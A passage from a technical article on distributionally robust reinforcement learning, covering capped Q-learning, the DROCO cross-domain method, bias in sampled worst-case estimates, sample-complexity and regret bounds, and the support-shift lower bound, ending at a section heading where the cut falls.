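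The formula also has a consequence that they do not discuss. If σ is the same for every state-action pair, so is κ, and subtracting a constant does not change which action is best in a continuing task. With σ = 0.09, the ledge is worth 0.9 × (0.99 − 0.09) = 0.810 and the inland path 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.09) = 0.774. The ledge leads by 0.036, as it does without the deduction. For κ to change the policy, the designer has to specify which transitions are less reliable. A cap can change a decision without this information, because the amount it deducts depends on how much of an action's value comes from outcomes above c.

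The guarantee for the algorithm rests on a coverage assumption. Take the optimal robust policy, and compare how often it visits each state-action pair under any kernel in the uncertainty set with how often the dataset contains that pair. The largest ratio, C*, must be finite. If a shift would often send the robot into a ditch, the dataset must show what happens in the ditch, even if a good policy never goes there in dry weather. With T recorded steps in an episodic problem, the learned policy's worst-case value is then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, within

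√( H⁶ S C* / T )

of the best possible for the relaxed set. In the discounted setting, the dataset is a single long trajectory, and the data collector must follow a fixed policy whose state frequencies settle down quickly from any starting state. An error of ε then requires on the order of SC*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) steps. Zhang and colleagues note that this matches ordinary offline Q-learning without variance reduction, so the allowance for changed dynamics does not worsen the rate.

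They tested the method on random problems with 20 to 50 states, where the radius varied between 0.1 and 0.5 from pair to pair. As the dataset grew from 1,000 to 20,000 steps, the worst-case value of its policies came closer to the optimum than with the confidence penalty alone. In an ablation on two further problems, each penalty alone beat ordinary Q-learning, and the two together did best. The size of κ is uncertain. The experiments use sets that limit the largest change in any single probability, but the closed form the paper lists for these sets is, by its own general formula, the one for total variation. If the code followed the list, the penalty was smaller than the sets require.

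The method also earned more reward than the single-penalty version in MountainCar and CartPole, two standard control problems, when the researchers randomly perturbed physical parameters such as gravity and pole length. They used one radius for all pairs and set it to the size of the perturbation, which a designer would not normally know. A uniform κ does not change the best action in a continuing task, so the gain probably has another cause. These tasks end at different times under different policies, so a deduction at every step can change which policy is best. It may also change what the agent learns from limited data.

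### DROCO

Qiao and colleagues presented DROCO (Dual-RObust Cross-domain Offline RL) at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. DROCO trains an agent on a small dataset from the target domain, where the agent will work, and a large one from a similar source domain, such as an imperfect simulator of a real robot. The agent must cope with both the difference between the two domains and later changes in the target domain, such as worn joints.

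The researchers first showed that existing methods handle later changes badly. They trained a simulated hopping robot with IGDF, a method that selects source transitions similar to target ones. The robot's score fell by 40.9 per cent under medium restrictions on its joints and by 72.4 per cent under severe ones. Smaller datasets made this worse. Under mild changes to the robot's body, the score fell by 21.8 per cent with the full target dataset and by 66.9 per cent with a tenth of it.

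DROCO's operator treats the two datasets differently. V(s′) is the highest value among the actions that the data contain in s′.

Target-domain transition: r + γ × V(s′)

Source-domain transition: r + γ × min over states s̄ within distance ε of s′ of V(s̄)

The operator is a contraction. Qiao and colleagues make no adjustment on the target data because these data are scarce and determine how well the agent performs when nothing changes. They choose ε large enough that the neighbourhood of each source outcome contains every possible target outcome. The learned values on the source data are then never too high, and the rest of ε protects against later changes. If the source and target outcomes are 0.3 apart on a line and ε is 0.5, the agent can tolerate a further shift of 0.2. The researchers state that a larger ε protects against larger shifts but makes the agent more conservative in an unchanged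 target.

The paper derives the update from a Wasserstein ball, which limits the average distance that probability moves. But the update limits how far each outcome can move, so it protects against a weaker adversary. Suppose the next state and its surroundings are worth 10, a cliff one metre away is worth 0, and ε is 0.1 metres. An adversary with an average limit can move a tenth of the probability to the cliff, which lowers the mean to 9. The update still gives 10, because the cliff is more than 0.1 metres away. The guarantee of Qiao and colleagues therefore covers small displacements of every outcome, such as a slightly shorter stride, but not a rare slip off the cliff.

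In practice, DROCO does not use a fixed ε. It trains several neural networks, seven by default, to predict next states in the target domain. For each source transition, the agent compares the value of the recorded next state with the lowest value among the predictions:

u = V(s′) − min over i of V(s′_i)

The target becomes r + γ × (V(s′) − βu), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the recorded state is worth 10 and the lowest prediction is worth 6, then u is 4, and the agent uses a next-state value of 6 when β = 1, 8 when β = 0.5 and 5.2 when β = 1.2. A larger β counters the overestimation that occurs when the predictions miss bad outcomes. A smaller β counters the underestimation that occurs because the minimum selects the most pessimistic prediction. Qiao and colleagues prove a bound on the overestimation at β = 1, but it is loose. With seven networks whose predictions are within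 0.05 of the truth in total variation, it allows an error of 52 per cent of the largest possible value.

DROCO also uses the Huber loss on source data, which is quadratic for errors below a threshold δ and linear above it. With δ = 30, an error of 60 therefore produces a gradient no larger than an error of 30 does. The loss limits the influence of a badly wrong target whether it is too high or too low, whereas a cap on the next-state value can only lower the target.

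Part of this pessimism would disappear with more data. The simulators in the experiments are deterministic, so with enough target data the networks should all predict the same next state. At β = 1, the penalty would then correct the source domain's error and leave no margin for changes such as worn joints. But DROCO remained more robust than the other methods when the target data increased from 10 to 100 per cent of the original datasets, so disagreement between the networks is probably not the only reason for its advantage.

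The main experiments use four simulated robots and datasets of four qualities, from mediocre to expert. The source domains have either jammed joints (a kinematic shift) or altered limbs and bodies (a morphology shift). Each source dataset has about a million transitions, and each target dataset is a tenth the size of the original D4RL dataset. The experiments compare DROCO with six other methods over five random seeds. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. In the unchanged target domain, DROCO averaged 69.1 after training with jammed-joint sources and had the best score in 9 of 16 cases. The next best method, OTDF, which selects source data by optimal transport, averaged 60.6. With altered bodies, the averages were 72.9 and 64.1.

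Qiao and colleagues then changed the target domain after training. The table shows scores for the half-cheetah, a running robot, trained on expert data with a source domain in which a joint was jammed. The scores after a change are calculated from the percentage losses they report.

| Change after training | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| Mild joint restriction | 54.4 | below 39.8 | below 23.8 |
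| Mild change of body | 39.0 | 29.9 | 10.0 |
| Strongest adversarial change of next state | 41.9 | 21.0 | 7.6 |

OTDF performs best of the three when nothing changes but falls behind DROCO under every change in the table. The adversarial test somewhat favours DROCO because it moves the robot to the nearby state with the lowest value, much as DROCO's own update does, so the mechanical changes are better evidence. DROCO's performance fell by 19.3 per cent under the joint restriction and 42.1 per cent under the change of body. The researchers attribute the difference to the source data, which contained jammed joints but no altered bodies. Neither of the other two methods is designed to handle changes after training, so the comparison does not show how DROCO would perform against other robust methods.

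The best β was 0.1 for one hopping-robot dataset and 1 for a walking-robot dataset. Values of at most 1 worked for most tasks, which suggests that underestimation was the more common problem. Fixing β at 1 for every task made the agents slightly more robust to later changes but generally lowered their scores in the unchanged target domain. Replacing the Huber loss with a squared error made the agents less robust under all the changes tested.

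## Estimating worst-case values from ordinary samples

During training, the agent sees next states drawn from the nominal kernel P0, but it has to use them to estimate a robust target, which is an average under the kernel that the adversary would choose. One sample per update is enough when the cap is fixed, but when the total variation budget is fixed instead, the obvious estimate is biased and correcting it takes more work.

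### Why a sampled worst case is biased

The obvious estimate treats the observed next states as the whole distribution and finds the worst case around them. Suppose again that an action leads to states worth 10, 4 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a budget of σ = 0.1, the worst-case mean is 5.2. After one transition to s′, the estimated distribution puts all its probability on s′. The adversary moves 0.1 of it to the worst state, so the estimate is 0.9 × V(s′), which is 9, 3.6 or 0. Over many transitions it averages

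0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.58

This is the worst-case mean for contamination with R = 0.1, because the adversary in the estimate takes a tenth of the probability from whichever state the agent saw.

If the agent draws several next states from the same state-action pair before it computes the worst case, the bias shrinks:

| Next states per estimate | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.58 |
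| 2 | 5.37 |
| 4 | 5.24 |
| 8 | 5.20 |

On average, the estimate is never below the true worst-case value. For a total variation ball, the worst-case mean is a maximum over thresholds, and the best threshold for a particular sample gives at least as high a value on that sample as the best threshold for the true distribution. Any bias is therefore upward and gives the agent less protection than the designer asked for.

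More data do not remove the bias if each update still uses one sample, because the agent averages more estimates whose mean is 5.58. The error also builds up over time. If every next-state average is too high by up to b, then by the contraction argument the learned values can be too high by up to γb/(1 − γ). For b = 0.38 and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 3.4.

The standard convergence theory for such algorithms assumes that this bias is absent. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) surveys methods that repeatedly move an estimate towards a noisy target, including Q-learning. Its main theorem requires a contraction and targets that are correct on average, given the current estimate. If the learning rate at step k is proportional to 1/k, with a large enough constant, the mean squared error also shrinks like 1/k. With a constant learning rate,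 the error levels off at a value proportional to that rate.

The problem is worse with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball. Its adversary cannot introduce new outcomes, so a ball around a single observed state contains only that state. The one-sample estimate is therefore V(s′), which averages 6.2, and the agent learns the ordinary value whatever the adversary's budget. A KL penalty's target needs no inner optimisation, but it has the same defect because the logarithm and exponential cancel when there is only one sample.

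### One sample is enough for a fixed cap

The clipped expectation E_P0[min(V, c)] is an average under P0, so min(V(s′), c) from one sampled next state is an unbiased estimate of it if V and c do not depend on the sampled s′. Q-learning meets this condition because it computes the target from the table it had before the transition. The cap can also be V_min + λ, since the agent can read V_min from the same table. If V_min is the minimum over only the next states possible under P0, the agent has to discover those states, and its cap will be too high until it has seen the worst of them.

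The clipped operator is a contraction, so Chen and Maguluri's theorem covers capped Q-learning when a simulator supplies a fresh next state for every state-action pair in each round. A simple argument also gives a sample size. Suppose the agent records n next states for each pair and solves the clipped Bellman equation with sample averages in place of averages under P0. At the true fixed point, the capped next-state values lie in an interval of length λ = c − V_min. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, each sample average is within about λ/√n of the true one, up to a logarithmic factor. The contraction argument turns this into an error of at most γλ/((1 − γ)√n) in the Q-table. To bring every entry within ε, the agent therefore needs on the order of

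SAλ² / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

samples in total, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. A lower cap reduces λ and so reduces this number, but the agent is then estimating a different value.

### Learning a threshold for each pair

With a fixed budget σ, the threshold for each state-action pair depends on the unknown P0. Jiao and Li developed a Q-learning algorithm that learns these thresholds from a single trajectory, so the agent can redirect high-value next states to the worst state.

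A slightly wrong threshold can ruin the redirection. In the example with σ = 0.1, the correct threshold is 10, and the agent should redirect one in five of the next states worth 10. If its estimate is 9.99, it redirects all of them, and the mean drops to 1.2. If its estimate is 10.01, it redirects none, and the mean stays at 6.2. Jiao and Li therefore estimate an interval that contains the threshold, together with a probability of redirecting states whose values fall inside it. For each pair, the agent finds the interval by bisection:

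1. Start with the interval from −0.1 to 1/(1 − γ), which contains every possible threshold.
2. Observe N transitions from the pair and record the share whose next state is worth more than the midpoint.
3. If the share is at least σ, make the midpoint the new lower end. If it is at most σ, make it the new upper end.
4. Repeat until the interval is no longer than a chosen tolerance.

Let p_L and p_R be the recorded shares above the lower and upper ends. The agent keeps next states worth no more than the lower end and redirects those worth more than the upper end. It redirects those in between with probability

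(σ − p_R) / (p_L − p_R)

For γ = 0.9, the first midpoint is 4.95. About half of the next states are worth more than that, so 4.95 becomes the lower end. The upper end is still 10, and no state is worth more, so the probability is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, the correct value. Sampling errors now have little effect. If the recorded share is 0.48 instead of 0.5, the agent redirects with probability 0.208, which moves 0.104 of probability instead of 0.1 and gives a mean of 5.16. With a tolerance of 0.01, the bisection takes ten rounds.

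The thresholds also depend on the value function, which changes as the agent learns. Jiao and Li handle this by dividing the trajectory into stages and saving the value function V_k at the end of stage k. The update in stage k is

Q(s,a) ← (1 − η_k) × Q(s,a) + η_k × [ r(s,a) + γ × V_{k−2}(s″) ]

where s″ is the next state after any redirection and η_k is the learning rate. The agent redirects states with the intervals that it estimated for V_{k−2} during stage k − 1. It also uses the transitions of stage k to estimate intervals for V_{k−1}, which it will need in stage k + 1. The value function and the intervals are thus already fixed when a new next state arrives, much as a cap is. The remaining bias comes from errors in the intervals, and it shrinks as N grows and the tolerance falls.

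The method stores two interval ends and a probability for each state-action pair, plus a few counters, so its memory grows in proportion to SA, not S²A. The schedule looks more suited to the proof than to practice. The first stage uses more than a third of the data, but its targets contain only the immediate rewards because the initial value function is zero, and the analysis assumes the agent already knows those rewards.

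The designer also has to supply σ, μ_min and the total number of transitions. μ_min is the long-run share of steps that the trajectory spends at its least visited state-action pair. It is hard to know in advance, and the algorithm uses it to set both N and the learning rates. If the designer overestimates μ_min, N is too large, and rarely visited pairs may not finish their bisection before the stage ends. If the designer underestimates it, each share comes from too few transitions. The policy that collects the data must also be fixed and keep visiting every pair, so the method does not address how to explore.

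### Sample sizes with and without robustness

Jiao and Li prove that, with high probability, every entry of the final Q-table is within ε of the optimal robust value after a number of steps on the order of

1 / ( μ_min (1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, σ} ε² ) + t_mix / ( μ_min (1 − γ) )

up to logarithmic factors. The mixing time t_mix is the number of steps after which the distribution of the current state-action pair is within 0.25 of its long-run distribution in total variation, wherever the trajectory started. The second term does not depend on ε, so it matters little when the required accuracy is high. With a simulator that can sample any pair on request, the second term disappears and SA replaces 1/μ_min.

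*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the benchmark for this result. It analyses a method that draws the same number of next states for every state-action pair, estimates the kernel from them and runs robust value iteration on the estimate. The method computes the worst case from an empirical distribution, which introduces bias, but it pools all the samples for a pair into one batch, so the bias shrinks as the data accumulate. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed, which matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. They construct two robust problems that are hard to tell apart and show that, with too few samples, any method fails on at least one with probability at least 1/8.

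The table compares the rates for a problem with S = 100, A = 10, γ = 0.99, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. It ignores constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratios between the numbers mean much.

| Problem and method | Rate with a simulator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best possible | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | 10¹¹ |
| Ordinary, Q-learning | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 10¹³ |
| Robust, best possible | SA / ((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, σ} ε²) | 10¹⁰ |
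| Robust, Jiao and Li | SA / ((1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, σ} ε²) | 10¹² |

On a single trajectory that visits all 1,000 pairs equally often, Jiao and Li's first term is also 10¹². If the trajectory visits the rarest pair only once in 100,000 steps, the term rises to 10¹⁴.

Jiao and Li's rate exceeds the best possible by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. Ordinary Q-learning misses the best possible rate for the ordinary problem by the same factor, and earlier work proved that it cannot do better. Jiao and Li conjecture that robust Q-learning cannot do better either. Variance reduction removes the factor in the ordinary case and might also do so in the robust case. It uses a large batch to compute an accurate reference update, then estimates only the changes from it.

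The comparison with Shi and colleagues also mixes two kinds of accuracy. They guarantee that the learned policy's worst-case value is within ε of the best possible, whereas Jiao and Li guarantee that the Q-table is within ε of the optimal one. A policy that picks the best action from such a table may lose up to 2ε at every step, or 2ε/(1 − γ) in total. Guaranteeing a policy within ε by this argument therefore requires a table accurate to (1 − γ)ε/2, which multiplies the first term of the bound by 4/(1 − γ)². The policy is often much better than this worst-case argument implies.

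### Why a larger radius can make learning cheaper

In the example, the best possible sample size is ten times smaller for the robust problem than for the ordinary one. The reason is that a stronger adversary makes the states more alike. From any state, it can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest robust value V_max therefore satisfies

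V_max ≤ 1 + γ × [ (1 − σ) × V_max + σ × V_min ]

Subtracting V_min from both sides and rearranging gives

V_max − V_min ≤ 1 / (1 − γ + γσ)

For γ = 0.99, this bound on the range is 100 without an adversary and about 9 with σ = 0.1. Sampled next-state values vary less when the range is smaller, so the agent needs fewer of them for a given ε. Shi and colleagues prove a similar bound and use it to obtain their rate. If σ is below 1 − γ, discounting already limits the range about as much as the adversary does, so the adversary no longer reduces the number of samples needed.

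The saving in samples depends on measuring accuracy in absolute units. If the values span only 9 instead of 100, an error of 0.1 is more likely to change which action looks best. If the designer instead wants an error of at most a thousandth of the range, the ordinary problem still needs ε = 0.1 and 10¹¹ samples, but the robust problem needs ε of about 0.01 and 10¹² samples, ten times as many.

The saving is also specific to total variation. For chi-square balls with a budget of about 1, Shi and colleagues prove that robust learning needs 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning. For very large budgets, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the budget.

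For example, a walk might be worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it ends in a fall, which has probability p. A chi-square budget of 1 lets the adversary raise that probability by √(p(1 − p)), so a nominal probability of 0.01 becomes 0.110 and one of 0.0025 becomes 0.052. The difference between them grows from 0.0075 to almost 0.06, so the agent has to estimate the probabilities of rare events very precisely. A total variation adversary adds σ to both probabilities, which leaves the difference at 0.0075.

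### Other ways around the bias

Wang and Zou avoid the bias by choosing an uncertainty set whose worst case is linear in P0. Under contamination, the target

r + γ × [ (1 − R) × V(s′) + R × V_min ]

is correct on average with one sample. Their algorithm learns from a single trajectory, uses as much memory as ordinary Q-learning and converges as fast up to a constant factor. Because designers rarely know the exact uncertainty set, *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adopts contamination as a tractable choice. But a uniform R only shortens the policy's horizon, so the easy statistics come with a weak form of protection.

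Multilevel Monte Carlo keeps the nonlinear worst-case calculation and estimates a correction for its bias. In the batch example, increasing the batch from one next state to two changes the average estimate by −0.21, from two to four by −0.13, and from four to eight by −0.04. Adding the corrections for all doublings to 5.58 gives 5.2. The agent picks one doubling at random, with larger batches less likely, computes its correction from fresh samples, and divides the result by the probability of picking that doubling. On average, this equals the sum of all the corrections.

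The estimate is noisy because the agent occasionally divides a correction by a very small probability. If those probabilities fall too slowly as the batches grow, the expected batch size is infinite. A common remedy is to cap the batch size, which leaves a small bias. The method also needs many next states sampled from the same state-action pair at once, which a single trajectory can't provide, though a simulator can.

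*Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary batches for KL balls, and its analysis controls the remaining bias. The adversary may change the reward distributions as well as the transitions. The paper's bounds stay finite as the KL budget d goes to zero and the robust problem becomes the ordinary one, whereas earlier bounds for this problem went to infinity.

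Their bounds depend on p_min, the smallest non-zero probability in the nominal model. When the chance of a slip is 0.01, a batch of 100 walks along the ledge has a 37 per cent chance of containing no fall. If it contains none, every model in the estimated KL ball gives a fall zero probability. The factor 1/p_min³ in their rate is a million for this ledge. According to Jiao and Li, the analysis also requires a budget no larger than about p_min. Covering the change from dry to wet weather took a KL budget of 0.145, well above 0.01, so the theorem probably does not apply to that change.

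| Method | Uncertainty | Data | Main condition | Samples for error ε, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap, recorded samples | TV penalty λ | Simulator | Cap chosen in advance | SAλ² / ((1 − γ)²ε²) |
| Wang and Zou | Contamination | Single trajectory | Linear worst case | As ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant |
| Jiao and Li | TV ball | Single trajectory | μ_min known | First term 1 / (μ_min (1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, σ} ε²) |
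| Multilevel Monte Carlo | KL ball | Simulator | Small d relative to p_min | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε² p_min⁶ d⁴) |
| Wang and colleagues, batches | KL ball | Simulator | Small d relative to p_min | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε² p_min³) |
| Wang and colleagues, variance-reduced | KL ball | Simulator | Small d relative to p_min | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε² p_min³) |

The methods in these rows have different objectives, so a smaller number does not make one better than another. A designer first has to decide which changes the policy should withstand.

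### Long-run average reward

Some tasks, such as managing a taxi fleet or a production line, have no natural discount factor, and the designer cares about the average reward per step over a long period. The machine from the earlier examples breaks with probability 0.1 and returns to work with probability 0.5, so it runs 0.5/0.6 = 83 per cent of the time and its average reward is 0.83. A total variation adversary with σ = 0.1 raises the probability of breaking to 0.2 and lowers the probability of returning to work to 0.4, which reduces the average reward to 0.67.

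The robust Bellman equation for this objective is

g + Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + min over p in U(s,a) of [ Σ over s′ of p(s′) × max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

where g is the best worst-case average reward. Adding a constant to every entry of Q leaves the equation true, so Q has no unique solution. Without γ, the usual contraction argument fails too, and earlier Q-learning results for this problem proved eventual convergence without a rate.

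*Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) proves that the number of samples its Q-learning algorithm needs grows as SA/ε², up to logarithms, for contamination, total variation and Wasserstein balls. The proof uses a distance between Q-tables that ignores constant shifts, and shows that the robust operator shrinks this distance by a fixed factor. The algorithm uses the one-sample target for contamination, and multilevel Monte Carlo with a limited batch size for total variation and Wasserstein balls. After each round of updates, it subtracts the value of one chosen state-action pair from the whole table to stop the entries from drifting. The remaining constants in the sample bound depend on the problem, and the theorem does not express them in terms of simple quantities such as an effective horizon.

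The result requires a simulator and assumes that no failure is permanent. Under every deterministic policy, the agent must be able to reach every state from every other state in the nominal environment, and the radius must be small enough that this remains true under the adversary. With σ = 0.5, the adversary could keep the machine broken forever, and the machine's average reward would be zero. A robot that cannot climb back after falling off a cliff violates the condition even without an adversary.

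An absolute cap makes no sense for this objective, because the values are defined only up to a constant. A cap of V_min + λ moves with the values and still gives an unbiased one-sample target. But Xu and colleagues analyse fixed uncertainty sets, so their proof does not directly apply to penalties. At a low λ, the penalised adversary may move all the probability to the worst state, which can make the other states unreachable.

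## Regret when the agent must explore

The sample sizes for a simulator or a fixed data-collecting policy assume that the agent does not have to decide where its data come from. An agent that learns from its own episodes has to choose between actions that look good and actions it knows little about, and a poor choice costs reward. Regret adds up these losses over K episodes of H steps each:

Regret(K) = sum over episodes k of [ V*(s₁) − V^k(s₁) ]

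Here s₁ is the start state, V* is the best achievable value, and V^k is the value of the policy the agent uses in episode k. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. If it grows in proportion to K, the agent keeps losing about the same amount in every episode.

### Three objectives and three regrets

This definition of regret can be used with different kinds of value. Nominal regret uses expected reward under P0, robust regret uses the worst-case value over an uncertainty set, and clipped regret uses the clipped value. In all three cases, the agent collects its data under P0.

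The table shows how far the three can diverge for the robot that chooses between the ledge and the inland path. Each walk is one episode, and the table gives the regret after K walks if the robot always takes the same path.

| Path taken | Nominal regret | Robust regret, TV budget 0.09 | Clipped regret, cap 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 0 | 0 | 0.008K |
| Inland | 0.036K | 0.032K | 0 |

After 10,000 walks inland, the robot has a nominal regret of 360 and a clipped regret of zero. The uncertainty set matters as much as the choice of objective. If the set contains only the dry and rainy kernels, robust regret is zero for the inland path and 0.045K for the ledge.

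Robust and clipped regret do not measure what happens during training. A robot that falls off the ledge in dry weather loses reward, but its robust regret depends only on the worst-case value of the policy it was following. The robot also cannot calculate its robust regret from its training rewards, because it collects those rewards under P0.

### Exploration through optimism

Until 2018 it was unclear whether Q-learning could explore efficiently at all. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, proved that it can if the agent adds a bonus to each target. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, restate the simpler of the two versions. Every entry of the table starts at H, the largest possible total reward. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest entry and updates that entry:

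Q_h(s,a) ← (1 − η_t) × Q_h(s,a) + η_t × [ r_h(s,a) + V_{h+1}(s′) + b_t ]

with η_t = (H + 1)/(H + t) and b_t = 2√(H³L/t)

Here t is the number of visits to this entry, L is a logarithmic factor, and V_{h+1}(s′) is the smaller of H and the largest entry in the next state. Clipping at H does not change the solution because H is a valid upper bound.

The bonus is large enough to outweigh bad luck in the observed next states, so with high probability every entry stays above its true optimal value. An action with a high entry is then either good or poorly explored. The agent loses nothing by taking a good action, and taking a poorly explored one shrinks its bonus and brings its entry closer to that value.

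The learning rate (H + 1)/(H + t) limits how much overestimates compound over H steps. An overestimate in one state enters the targets of earlier states and stays in their averages. With the rate 1/t, which gives a plain average, the total weight of one old overestimate in all later estimates grows with the logarithm of the number of visits, and this factor multiplies over H steps. With (H + 1)/(H + t), the total weight is at most 1 + 1/H, so the factor over H steps is at most (1 + 1/H)^H, which is below 2.72. For H = 10, the learning rate at the hundredth visit is 0.1 instead of 0.01, so early, inflated targets lose weight much faster.

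Over T = KH total steps, the regret of this version is at most on the order of √(H⁴SAT), up to logarithmic factors. A finer bonus that uses the observed variance of next-state values reduces this to √(H³SAT). No algorithm can do better than √(H²SAT) on every problem. *Is Q-Learning Provably Efficient? An Extended Analysis* (2020) points out that the bound for the finer bonus also has a term of order √(H⁹S³A³), which dominates when T is small. With H = 10 and 1,000 state-action pairs, T must exceed 10¹² before the √(H³SAT) term is larger, even ignoring logarithmic factors.

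The constants are also conservative. In the same problem with a million steps and a failure probability of 0.01, b_t is about 322/√t, which exceeds the largest possible return, 10, until the agent has visited an entry more than a thousand times.

Agents often do better than these worst-case rates because one action is clearly best. Zhang, Zheng and Xue define the gap of an action as how far its optimal Q-value falls below the best in that state. They prove that the expected regret of the simpler version grows only with log T when the gaps are fixed, with a bound that contains a term of order H⁵ log(SAT)/gap for each suboptimal action at each state and step. A cap of 0.9 reduces the robot's gap from 0.036 under the nominal objective to 0.008, so if the same kind of bound holds with clipping, a term of this form would be more than four times as large.

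### The same argument with a cap

To learn the clipped objective, the agent replaces V_{h+1}(s′) in the update with min(V_{h+1}(s′), c). The sketch below adapts the proof of Jin and colleagues, and its rate does not come from *Clipped Q-Learning*. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and a cap c between 0 and H, fixed in advance.

The proof first shows that the entries stay above the optimal clipped values, by induction backwards from the last step. If this holds at step h + 1, the capped estimates there are at least as high as the capped true values, because capping never reverses the order of two values. The entry at step h can then be too low only through an unlucky run of next states. Capped values lie between 0 and c, so after t visits such a run lowers the entry by at most about c√(HL/t), and a bonus of this size is enough to offset it. The ordinary bonus is the same expression with H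 in place of c.

The second task is to bound how much the agent overestimates along the way. Let G_h be the sum, over all episodes, of the gap between the agent's estimate at the state it visits at step h and the clipped value of the policy it is using. Since the estimates are optimistic, the clipped regret is at most G₁. Each estimate is a weighted average of old targets, and each old target contains an overestimate at a next state that the agent really observed. Since the cap never enlarges a difference, the overestimates do not grow when they pass through it. This gives

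G_h ≤ (1 + 1/H) × G_{h+1} + bonuses at step h + smaller terms

The smaller terms come from the first visit to each entry and from the randomness of the current next state. Unrolling the recursion over H steps multiplies the bonuses by less than 2.72. At one step, the bonuses sum to at most about c√(HSAKL), because the sum is largest when the agent spreads its visits evenly over the state-action pairs. Over all H steps, the clipped regret is therefore at most on the order of

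c × √(H²SAT)

up to logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with T. Setting c = H recovers the ordinary rate of √(H⁴SAT).

For H = 10 and c = 2, the cap makes the bound five times smaller. Much of this reduction comes from the smaller scale of the clipped values, which cannot exceed 1 + c = 3, while ordinary values can reach 10. As a share of the largest possible value, the bound falls by only a third.

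The proof works because the clipped objective averages over next states drawn from P0, and the agent's own trajectory consists of such states. Errors at step h therefore trace to errors at states the agent visits, where it will correct them. Under a fixed total variation budget, they trace to errors at states the adversary would choose, which the agent may never visit.

### States that training never reaches

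*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can make robust learning impossible. Its example has a good state, which earns 1 per step, and a bad state, which earns nothing. An episode has three steps and starts in the good state. Under P0, the agent never leaves the good state. In the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The environment has two versions, which differ only in which action is better.

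Take p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and a total variation budget of σ = 0.1. The adversary sends the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability 0.1, and in the bad state it also lowers the chance of escape by 0.1. The worst-case value from the start is

Better action in the bad state: 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79

Worse action in the bad state: 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.71

The agent never sees the bad state in training, so both versions produce identical data. If it picks each action half the time, it loses 0.04 per episode on average. Any other rule loses more in one of the two versions. After 10,000 episodes, the robust regret is at least 400 in one version, and it keeps growing at the same rate. Lu and colleagues chain copies of the example to obtain a lower bound on the order of σHK for longer episodes.

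The problem is called the curse of support shift, because the worst-case kernel reaches outcomes outside the support of the nominal kernel. A tiny chance of reaching the bad state in training does not help much. If the good state leads there with probability 2^(−H), the agent needs exponentially many episodes in H to learn anything about the bad state. A simulator that can start from any state removes the difficulty, since the agent can try both actions in the bad state.

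Dong and co-authors (2022) had earlier claimed regret of order √K for total variation balls when every next state has positive probability under P0. Lu and colleagues reply that the proof misuses a lemma and that the bound is invalid. The difficulty also arises with several agents. In *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) construct a game in which every learning algorithm's regret grows in proportion to σK.

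Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the lowest optimal robust value across all states is zero. The adversary then sends the agent to a state where every policy has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent has nothing useful to learn there. The assumption fails in the hard example because a good action in the bad state leads out of it.

Under this assumption, the worst case over the total variation ball equals (1 − σ) times the worst case over a density-ratio set, in which no outcome may become more than 1/(1 − σ) times as likely. In the earlier example with values 10, 4 and 0 and σ = 0.1, the worst-case mean over the density-ratio set is 5.78. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 5.2, the worst-case mean over the total variation ball. The density-ratio adversary cannot introduce new outcomes, so the agent can learn everything it needs from the training environment.

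The assumption holds whenever the agent can earn no reward in some state and cannot leave it, such as the bottom of the robot's cliff. Lu and colleagues apply it to a warehouse that earns no further reward once its backlog of orders passes a threshold. A designer cannot, in general, satisfy the assumption by adding such a state to the model artificially. The addition is harmless when the budget σ is 0, but when σ is positive, the adversary will send the agent to the new state, and the agent then learns a policy that guards against a failure that may not exist.

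Their algorithm estimates P0 from counts, computes optimistic and pessimistic robust values by backward recursion, and acts on the optimistic ones. Its robust regret is at most on the order of

√( min{H, 1/σ} × H²SAK )

up to logarithmic factors. With σ = 0 this is the best possible rate for ordinary learning. With H = 100 and σ = 0.1, the agent needs about a tenth as many episodes for the same accuracy, for the reason that Shi and colleagues found with a simulator: a stronger adversary narrows the range of values.

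### Why a fixed cap escapes the hard example

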